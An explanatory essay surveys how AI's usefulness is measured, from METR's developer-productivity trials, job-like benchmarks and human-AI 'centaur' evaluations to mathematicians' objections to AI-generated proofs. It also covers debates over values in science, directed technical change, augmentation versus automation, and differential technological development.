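By early 2025 language models were doing well on programming tests, and most experts expected them to save programmers a lot of time. METR tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 jobs, the researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

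Earlier workplace studies counted lines of code or the changes developers submitted. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because the code may be longer or developers may split one change into several. METR avoided this version of Goodhart's problem by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took.

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes. Economists predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62. With AI, it took the equivalent of 119 minutes. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes. The estimated 19% slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but all three groups had predicted a large speedup.

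The conditions were unusually hard for AI because METR's developers already knew their code very well and their projects had strict standards. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster, although with a wide margin of error. Both results could be right, because everyone in the Google trial did the same assigned task, whereas METR's developers worked on their own projects.

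The slowdown finding is also out of date. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

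In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) think these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One completed none of the jobs on which AI was forbidden. If AI saves 70% of the time on half of a developer's work and 10% on the other half, the true saving is 40%, but the trial will find only 10% if the developer submits jobs only from the second half. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. It also struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once.

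In a later pilot, METR gave every participant AI and varied the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of people being reluctant to work without AI, but it can only compare one model with another. The pilot also used a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of task current models do best.

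The most durable finding of the first trial is that experienced people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by almost 40 percentage points. A company therefore can't show that its model is useful by citing satisfied users, any more than by citing a high benchmark score.

### Tests closer to real work

Some researchers have tried to close the gap by making the test more like a job. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes to software by whether the people who maintain the project would accept them. Maintainers care about things that automatic checks often miss, such as whether other programmers will be able to understand the code next year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the benchmark in November.

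*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It uses 322 jobs, including translation, accounting and engineering, that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Experienced freelancers divided each job into five to twenty requirements and rated the importance of each. They then judged the AI's work on every requirement and explained their decisions. Yi and colleagues plan to keep adding new jobs, which should also slow contamination.

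For UpBench, Yi and colleagues at Upwork left out hourly projects and chose simple, clearly described jobs for a fixed price. A model therefore seldom has to work out what a vague client wants, which can be the hardest part of freelance work. The benchmark measures progress by jobs that clients were willing to pay for, so a laboratory that aimed at it would be aiming at much the same economic value as OpenAI does in its Charter.

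### Scoring people and AI together

Nearly all of these tests measure what AI can do by itself. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that this steers the field towards replacing people. Researchers usually call a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They have much less reason to build a system that asks good questions, admits uncertainty or leaves its user better informed, because few benchmarks give points for any of these.

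The most accurate system may not be the one people work best with. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly, and its mistakes look just like its correct answers. Its user can only accept everything, so together they get 90%. Model B answers 85% correctly and flags the other 15% as doubtful. If the user can answer four-fifths of the doubtful questions, together they get 97%. Model A would still rank first on a leaderboard of models working alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse with the more accurate system because they couldn't predict when it would be wrong.

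In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a team of a person and a program. Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour remains relevant. They suggest ongoing leaderboard competitions for human-AI teams, and randomised trials to measure what each change to a team contributes.

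Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone for cheap screening and for systems that must work alone, such as self-driving cars. Developers would then try designs with simulated users, and test systems with real people before release. For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues suggest real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would also give people new problems to solve without AI before and after the session, to see whether working with it had improved their skills.

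Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built something similar in *CentaurEval*. Forty-five students and recent graduates who regularly used AI each attempted four programming tasks, two alone and two with GitHub's Copilot assistant. They had an hour for each task. Claude Sonnet 4 also attempted 450 tasks by itself.

| Who attempted the tasks | Attempts | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 450 | 0.67% |
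| AI, with a person fixing only procedural failures | 450 | 2.89% |
| Person alone | 90 | 18.89% |
| Person with AI | 90 | 31.11% |

People passed 28 of their 90 attempts with AI and 17 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was largest on the hardest tasks, where the pass rate rose from 6.7% to 23.3%. About half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

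The first row of the table, however, reflects how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a type of problem only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of the examples and other leading models at most 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down anyone without AI. The results therefore show that researchers can measure what a person and an AI add to each other, but not how much they add in ordinary programming. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues accept that newer ones may no longer need a person's help on some of the tasks.

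The most obvious objection to tests of this kind is their cost. A laboratory can run an automatic benchmark overnight, but for these tests researchers must recruit and pay people, who can't attempt the same problem twice as if it were new. People also vary in skill, including skill at using AI, so researchers need many of them. If people passed 31% of tasks with one model and 36% with another, researchers would need about 1,400 separate attempts with each model, each taking up to an hour, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Kulveit and colleagues hope that shared facilities and simulated users will reduce the cost, but they concede that current simulations probably understate tiredness, bias and the variety of real users.

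A deeper problem arises when the person no longer adds anything. Centaurs, teams of a person and a chess program, were stronger than programs alone for some years, but today's programs are so good that a person's corrections seldom help. Suppose one model solves 40% of tasks alone and 70% with a person, and its successor solves 75% alone and 80% with a person. The successor ranks higher on what the team achieves but much lower on how much the person contributes, which falls from 30 percentage points to 5. A company could improve its rank on the second measure by making its model worse at working alone.

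A team score doesn't by itself protect a role for people, because a model that does everything while its user clicks "accept" could rank first. Researchers who want people to stay skilled would have to measure people's skills directly, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest with their before-and-after tests. They would also have to decide how much finished work to give up for it, which depends on what they value.

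### Proofs without understanding

Mathematicians faced this problem suddenly in September 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

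The medallists object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark. Famous problems used to be good measures of progress because nobody could solve one without new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years studying and simplifying the solution, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. Tao and the other signatories therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work.

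This differs from the usual failure of a benchmark because a correct proof does solve the problem. The measure became less reliable because machines can now produce proofs that no person has yet understood. Such a proof may be enough for a company testing its model's reasoning, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still has most of the work to do.

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he recalls trying at about eleven to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have gaps of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that a similar pattern holds for every power. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand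 the subject much better when he later met it in class. If he had got a proof from a machine, he might never have studied the gaps.

Gowers nevertheless refused to sign, because he doesn't think understanding is the only proper aim of mathematics. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, others the reverse, and he thinks the field has benefited from having both. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) also sees no consensus about the field's goals. If even this small discipline has no shared goal, that is a reason to doubt that all of AI research should have one.

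Others think mathematicians should blame themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the mathematician Levent Doğan points out that universities have long judged researchers by how many papers they publish. He finds it odd to reward output for decades and then complain when machines become very efficient at producing it. His point also applies to AI companies, which chose a measure of success that mathematicians had made prestigious.

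Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote the other response, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. Mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand, and he compares the loss of old problem-solving skills to the loss of traditional navigation after GPS. The comparison works well for people who only need the result, such as an engineer who relies on a proved formula without knowing the proof. It works less well for a student who is learning to ask new questions, because working through the problem is part of what the student came to learn.

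In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes a replacement for the old measure. He wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody might have thought of an idea. A proof can begin with a strange definition as long as every step is correct, but a motivated explanation introduces the definition only after the reader has seen why it is needed, and may begin with a plausible mistake. Sanderson admits that no computer will ever be able to check such an explanation the way it checks a proof, but he thinks a reader can still ask whether the origin of each new idea is clear.

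Litt warns against rewarding skills merely because AI is currently worse at them, since models improve faster than universities change their rules. Sanderson values explanations for a better reason, but his measure could fail in the same way if machines start to write excellent explanations that nobody reads. Mathematicians could guard against this by giving graduate students a new explanation, then asking them to solve a related problem they couldn't solve before. This would be slow and noisy, like any test that involves people, but an AI system could do well only if the students learned something.

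## The case for explicit value choices in technology

Some critics of AGI hold that the direction of technology always reflects somebody's values, so people should state those values and argue over them. Mathematicians have a similar argument about what mathematics is for when they debate whether universities should reward proofs or explanations. The critics' view is broader than the complaint that AI researchers treat intelligence as value-neutral, because it applies to every technological goal, including those the critics favor.

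The second half of the thesis doesn't follow from the first. A town's restaurants reflect the tastes of its diners without any collective decision about which ones should open. To justify an open debate about AI, the critics also have to show that unstated choices go wrong in ways that stated ones might not. Philosophers have mostly studied where values enter research, and economists have mostly studied what steers invention when nobody is deliberately steering it.

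### Choosing questions and accepting answers

Values can influence what a scientist studies and whether the scientist accepts the result. The philosopher Heather Douglas reports in *Values in Science* that philosophers of science never contested the first kind of influence. A funder who chooses malaria research over baldness research makes a value judgement, and so does a company that chooses AGI over better weather forecasts. Defenders of value-free science reply that these choices come before the science begins and don't affect whether the results are true, just as a proof is still valid if someone found it for prize money.

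This concession supports most of the critics' case, because adopting a north-star goal is a way of choosing questions. It is more controversial to claim that values also belong in judging answers. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) found the argument from choosing problems "utterly too frail" and looked for values inside the scientific method instead. He reasoned that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. On his account, people should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

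Let C be the harm from accepting a false hypothesis, D the harm from rejecting a true one, and p the probability that the hypothesis is true. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − p)C and rejecting has an expected harm of pD, so accepting is better when p is greater than C/(C + D). No experiment can determine C or D, but they determine how sure the tester should be. If wrongly approving the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the tester should be 99.9% sure. If wrongly approving the buckles is three times as bad as wrongly scrapping them, 75% is enough.

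Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the doctor needs to be 99.9% sure, the vet needs to be 95% sure and the evidence supports 99%, any single verdict will be wrong for one of them. The scientist should give both the 99% figure and let each decide.

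Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey responded that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. For instance, textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

Jeffrey's advice is good, and some AI evaluators follow it in spirit. METR gave a range of estimates for how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and left readers to decide how worried to be. But scientists also make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas extends Rudner's argument to argue that scientists take similar risks when they choose a method or classify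 their data.

In her main example, researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancer. Toxicologists disagreed about some of the slides, and repeating the study with better methods would have cost millions of dollars. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does, and regulators who see only the final figures can't correct for that choice.

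Testers of AI systems face the same problem. If 10 of 1,000 test runs are clearly dangerous and another 30 are ambiguous, the rate of dangerous behaviour is either 1% or 4%, depending on how the testers count the ambiguous runs. They can publish both figures, as Jeffrey would presumably want. But a study with ten such choices has 1,024 possible results, which is too many for readers to go through. The testers therefore have to choose, and they should consider which mistake would be worse.

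In her later survey, Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which they are themselves a reason for a choice, from an indirect role, in which they only help decide how much evidence is enough. She allows the direct role when scientists choose projects and rule out cruel methods, but not when they interpret evidence, because wanting a drug to be safe is no reason to think it is. Critics object that nobody can see which role a value plays in a scientist's thinking. Douglas replies that we can watch how the scientist responds to new evidence. Someone whose values only set the standard of proof should change their view as the evidence against it grows, and someone who never does is either applying an extreme standard or thinking wishfully.

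Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion that scientists make value judgments in the case of those who advise policymakers. Such advice is probably where the conclusion matters most for AI. It matters a good deal in deciding whether a company has enough evidence to call a model safe, but little in deciding whether a model's proof is correct, which a computer can check. The company that wants to release the model is a poor choice to decide alone how to weigh releasing an unsafe model against holding back a safe one, because other people would suffer if an unsafe model were released.

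### What machine-learning papers valued

The most detailed study of the values AI researchers express, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and recorded every quality presented as desirable. They started with a few ethical principles from earlier work and added new values as they found them, annotating more than 3,500 sentences. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of their judgements about individual values.

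Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent didn't mention a societal need, 17% named one without explaining how the work related to it, 11% explained the connection to some extent and 4% explained it rigorously. Two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work could do harm. Over the ten years, the share of papers with corporate funding or authors nearly doubled, to 79%.

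These figures show what researchers thought would impress their reviewers. Conference papers are short, and researchers may care about the people their work affects without mentioning them. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers defined values such as performance in ways that favour the already powerful. That conclusion depends on their reading of the papers and doesn't follow from the percentages. NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work in 2020, so more recent papers probably discuss harms more often, though an author can satisfy such a rule with a paragraph of boilerplate.

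The study shows that an influential part of the field rarely explained in print why its goals were worth pursuing, but it can't show that the researchers would have chosen better goals if they had been required to explain. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other areas of computer science, but leaves for future work the question of whether the values correlate with funding or citations. Testing for those correlations would be a first step toward finding out who influences researchers' values.

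### An ideal conversation about research

If researchers and funders should state their values, they also need some way to decide between them. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, proposed the standard of well-ordered science. Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote his definition, in which the choice of problems "would be endorsed by an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view". In this imagined conversation, citizens first learn what each line of research might achieve, because Kitcher fears a "tyranny of the ignorant" if the public votes on research as things stand. They then explain their wishes to one another, revise them out of respect for other people's needs, and try to agree on priorities. Experts estimate how likely each project is to deliver what the citizens want.

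The experts' estimates of success can change which project should get funding. For example, citizens might value an early test for pancreatic cancer at 60 points and a general research assistant with the same budget at 200. If the experts give the test a 50% chance of success and the assistant 10%, the expected values are 30 and 20, so the test should get the money. If they give the assistant a 20% chance, its expected value rises to 40 and the assistant should be funded instead. People with the same values can therefore disagree about whether to pursue AGI because they disagree about its chance of success, and more debate about values won't resolve that.

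Kitcher's standard is useful for condemning very lopsided priorities. Critics of health research often cite the "10/90 gap", the claim that only 10% of spending goes to diseases that cause 90% of the world's disease burden. *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (Keren, 2013) argues that such neglect would fail any plausible test of equality, so we can condemn it without knowing exactly what the ideal citizens would say.

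In closer cases, someone does need to know how Kitcher's ideal debate would turn out, but no one can hold it. Larroulet Philippi, in *Well-Ordered Science*, argues that because the debate's results are unknowable, it can't serve as a benchmark for real research. Keren adds that many of the usual reasons for democracy apply only to real votes. For example, taking part in politics may make people better citizens, but an imaginary debate can't have that effect. He also notes that people have a right to decide how to use their own property without a vote. This is a problem for applying Kitcher's ideal to AI, since private companies do most of the leading research. *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science* similarly argues that Kitcher paid too little attention to how commercial science has become.

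### How profit steers invention

A company's research has a direction whether or not anyone debates it, because inventors tend to work on whatever pays. In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) sets out a simple theory in which inventors can make tools for skilled or unskilled workers. If skilled workers are scarce, the things they make are expensive, so improving their tools earns more per sale. This price effect favours inventing for the scarcer group, while the market size effect favours the larger group because it buys more tools. The market size effect tends to be stronger when buyers can easily replace one group's products with the other's, because scarcity then hardly raises the price.

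Acemoglu uses the theory to explain why new technology favoured skilled workers for much of the twentieth century but not during the early Industrial Revolution. As more people went to university, it became more profitable to invent things for graduates to use. Around 1800, inventors designed factory machines for a large supply of unskilled workers. Neither outcome required anyone to decide whom technology should favour.

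In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied the theory to clean and dirty energy. They also assumed that inventors build on earlier work in the same field, so a field that is ahead tends to stay ahead. A small example shows why temporary help can then have a permanent effect. Line A has a productivity of 1.2 and line B has 1.0. Researchers always join the line that pays better, and pay depends on productivity. Each round of research raises a line's productivity by 10%. For two rounds, a government adds 25% to what researchers earn in line B.

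| Start of round | Line A | Line B | B's pay with the subsidy | Researchers join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.25 | B |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.375 | B |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.21 | No subsidy | B |

From the third round, B leads without help. Without the subsidy, researchers would have kept joining A, and the gap would have widened each round. If the government had waited five rounds, A would have reached 1.93, and the subsidy would have had to start above 93% and continue for seven rounds. Acemoglu and his colleagues similarly concluded that delaying the switch to clean energy makes it much more expensive.

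The result depends on three assumptions. First, users must be willing to switch from A's product to B's. If they need both, neglecting A makes its product scarce and expensive, and researchers drift back when the subsidy ends. Second, progress in B must do little to help A. If A gains 5% whenever B gains 10%, the subsidy has to last four rounds instead of two. Third, researchers must be able to move between A and B, which is easier for programmers than for people who have spent twenty years studying one kind of engine.

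The example also assumes that B can improve as fast as A. If B gains only 5% a round, four rounds of subsidy still put it ahead, at about 1.22. Researchers then stay with B, even though it improves only half as fast as A could have. The same mechanism that helps a neglected technology catch up can therefore lock in a government's mistake, which is one reason many economists distrust such planning.

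This theory undermines the word "always" in the critics' thesis. A's early lead may have been an accident, and the researchers who joined it may have cared only about their pay, in which case nobody chose the outcome because they thought it was good. But a market isn't neutral, since it gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money. A treatment for baldness can attract more research than a vaccine for a disease of the very poor without anyone believing that hair matters more than life. A more defensible thesis is that the direction of technology always affects things people value, whether or not anyone chose it. This version also gives the better reason for an open debate, which is that nobody has checked whether an unchosen direction is a good one.

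### Imitating people or helping them

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He distinguishes AI that imitates people, and so can replace them, from AI that augments them by helping them do things they couldn't do before. The trap is that workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and may then lose the political influence they would need to change course. He thinks AI researchers, companies and governments all have too much incentive to pursue AI that imitates people. Researchers have treated matching people as the great challenge of their field since Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950. Brynjolfsson helped propose "centaur evaluations" in 2025 to give them a different challenge.

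Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is less ambitious than it sounds. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because none of those jobs produced them. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from new things. This is a good objection to the goal of only matching people, but a weaker one to the AGI that its supporters now describe, which would also invent new things.

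Taxes are a clearer case of a hidden choice. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. If a person can do a job for $80 before tax and a machine can do it for $90, adding taxes of 25% and 5% makes the person cost $100 and the machine $94.50. A company will automate the job even though the machine uses more resources. Few voters have said they want a tax system that favours machines over people, so people might well change it if someone pointed it out.

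In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that new technology spreads prosperity only when it creates new work and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. That same year, they and David Autor called for "pro-worker" AI, such as tools that would let electricians and nurses take on more expert tasks. Their proposals include taxing labour and capital more equally and funding research on AI that complements workers.

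Some evidence suggests that the distinction between imitating and helping matters in practice. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, about 1,600 of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined US payroll records and found that employment had fallen among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where people used AI to automate tasks. Employers may have cut those jobs partly for other reasons, but the pattern is what Brynjolfsson's theory predicts.

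Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, reject the distinction between automating work and helping workers as a guide for inventors. They point out that automating one person's skill can help many other people. Drivers of London's black cabs spend years memorising the city's streets to earn their licence. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but let far more people carry passengers for a living. A funding agency in the 1990s that supported only technology to help existing workers might have turned down navigation software.

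Autor and Neil Thompson reported in 2025, from forty years of American data, that when machines took over the simplest parts of a job, the remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose but fewer people could do it. When machines took over the expert parts, wages fell and employment grew. So even people who want AI to serve workers have to decide which workers it should serve, and whether higher pay matters more than more jobs.

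This weakens the case for a simple rule favouring augmentation, but it strengthens the case for stating values, because people disagree about what counts as "helping workers".

### Choosing by risk

Some people would choose between technologies mainly by how dangerous they are. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought people could seldom stop a dangerous technology forever, but could often influence the order in which technologies arrive.

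The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the overall speed of development. If engineered viruses become easy to make in year 5 and a good defence against them arrives in year 8, the world is exposed for three years. With a 2% chance of disaster in each of those years, the total risk is about 5.9%. Delaying both technologies by two years leaves the risk at 5.9%, while bringing the defence forward by two years cuts it to 2%. A general slowdown helps only if defenders use the extra time better than attackers do.

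In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three kinds of technology that deserve priority. Safety technologies make another technology less dangerous. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for the genes of deadly viruses. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the damage from something other people build. Substitutes provide a similar benefit with less risk, so biologists might study a harmless relative of a virus instead of the virus. This list is more useful to a funder than "make AI beneficial", because the funder can ask which risk a project reduces and by how much.

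Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed an approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He wants faster progress in technologies that help people protect themselves, including better ventilation against disease, more secure software and tools for judging disputed claims online. He also wants these defences to be decentralised, because he fears powerful governments and companies as well as terrorists. In 2025 he added that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if stronger measures prove necessary.

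These proposals share a principle but rest on different values. In 2019 Bostrom considered whether civilisation might need extremely effective policing and a strong form of global government to survive some future inventions. Buterin would count much of that as a danger in itself. Two funders could both follow differential development yet disagree about whether a worldwide surveillance system is a protective technology.

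AGI is especially hard to classify. A program that designs vaccines is mostly defensive and one that designs viruses is mostly dangerous, but a general system could do both. Using the principle to decide whether to build AGI therefore requires a forecast of who would use it first and for what. The principle is easier to apply to narrower decisions, such as letting hospitals and software maintainers use a powerful model months before everyone else.

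### Is general intelligence worth having?

David Klotz's *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) questions a value that supporters of AGI usually take for granted, asking whether general intelligence has been good for the only species that has much of it. Horseshoe crabs have survived for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. After the asteroid impact that killed most dinosaurs, the survivors tended to be small animals that could eat many things or shelter underground, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped them. Klotz also cites evidence that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they reproduce slowly.

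His main argument is that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the species using it. For example, the reasoning that produced nuclear physics also produced nuclear weapons. He thinks AGI would inherit this problem even if it shared human values, because a powerful problem-solver can change the world faster than it can predict the results. Most writers on AI risk worry instead about a system with the wrong goals, but giving AGI the right goals wouldn't remove the problem he describes.

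Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak because it sets a whole group of species, most of them extinct, against a single species, humans. He concedes that looking only at surviving lineages biases the comparison. More importantly, survival is a value he has chosen, and few people would swap a human life for a crab's because crabs have been around longer. Klotz grants that understanding and beauty may be worth having for their own sake, and that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He doesn't show that general intelligence is bad, but he does show that its success over only 300,000 years can't prove that more of it would be good.

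Jonathan Rowson, a philosopher and chess grandmaster, makes a simpler argument in *AGI: The tragic irony and the wrong priority* (2026). He doubts that many of the world's major problems, apart from those in medicine, come from a shortage of general intelligence. He blames greed, perverse incentives, warmongering and delusion, and expects more intelligence to amplify these faults instead of correcting them.

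Rowson's argument challenges the claim that intelligence is a means to most other ends. It is right about many wars, where the leaders on both sides know how to stop. But Rowson draws too sharp a line between problems of intelligence and problems of will, because an invention can sometimes make up for a lack of will. A vaccine that doesn't need refrigeration can reach villages whose government never cared enough to give them electricity. Somebody still has to decide to develop that vaccine, and the people who need it have little money to pay for it.

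## How well deliberate goals have steered technology

Companies that aim at AGI and critics who want a better goal both assume that a declared goal can steer research. A decision to develop a vaccine for people who can't pay for it, for example, helps them only if it leads to a vaccine. Scientists have debated this assumption since the 1930s, and declared goals have had mixed success in steering research programmes.

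### Planned science and its critics

The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that society should plan research around human needs, as he thought the Soviet Union was doing. In January 1943 many distinguished scientists met in London and resolved that research would no longer be an end in itself. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was the planners' best-known opponent. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he calls the hope of guiding science towards public welfare generous but "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

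Polanyi explains why with a jigsaw puzzle that several helpers must finish as fast as possible. Giving each helper an equal share of the pieces would fail, because few of the pieces in any share fit together. Putting one person in charge would limit the group to what that person can see. The helpers do best if they work in sight of one another and each watches for the next step that someone else's piece makes possible. He thought scientists do this when they read one another's results and choose their next problem.

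In January 1945 a BBC radio programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the theory was forty years old. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If they couldn't foresee the bomb then, Einstein certainly couldn't have aimed at it when he developed the theory. Polanyi concluded that people can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it.

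But the bomb came from one of the most tightly directed programmes in history, which was nearly finished when Polanyi spoke on the radio. Although nobody could have planned the discovery of relativity, a government could plan a weapon once physicists had discovered how to split the atom. Polanyi expressly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. According to Fehér, he separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which serves practical purposes. His argument therefore applies to AGI only as far as AGI depends on discoveries still to be made.

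Polanyi's other evidence is an attempt at planning that he took part in. In 1945 the committee that distributed public money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, including one in analytic chemistry, but nobody at his university mentioned the recommendation to him. He thought this proved that a central authority can't improve on scientists' own choices, but it is better evidence that a list without funding changes very little. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks he should have drawn more moderate conclusions.

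### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, identified a different problem in 1980. While a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, a town could easily have kept cars out in 1900, but it had no reason to expect smog. By 1960 it knew about the smog, but people had already built their homes and shops around the car.

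*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, what people can know and who has the power to act. Collingridge thought people could reduce the problem by keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes they could correct. He favoured many small units over a few large ones that depend on expensive, specialised equipment. His advice weighs against relying on a single design, whether the goal is AGI or something more benign.

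*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with decades of experience and finds it real but often manageable. Regulators have done well when a technology was new but its way of causing harm was familiar. They can measure the exhaust from any new engine, for example. They have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers built several layers of precaution into a fairly small number of standardised systems. They have struggled with harms that depend on how people react to an invention, and with "weakly defined" technologies, which include AI. The term "AI" covers many activities with different risks, so a rule about it can easily restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

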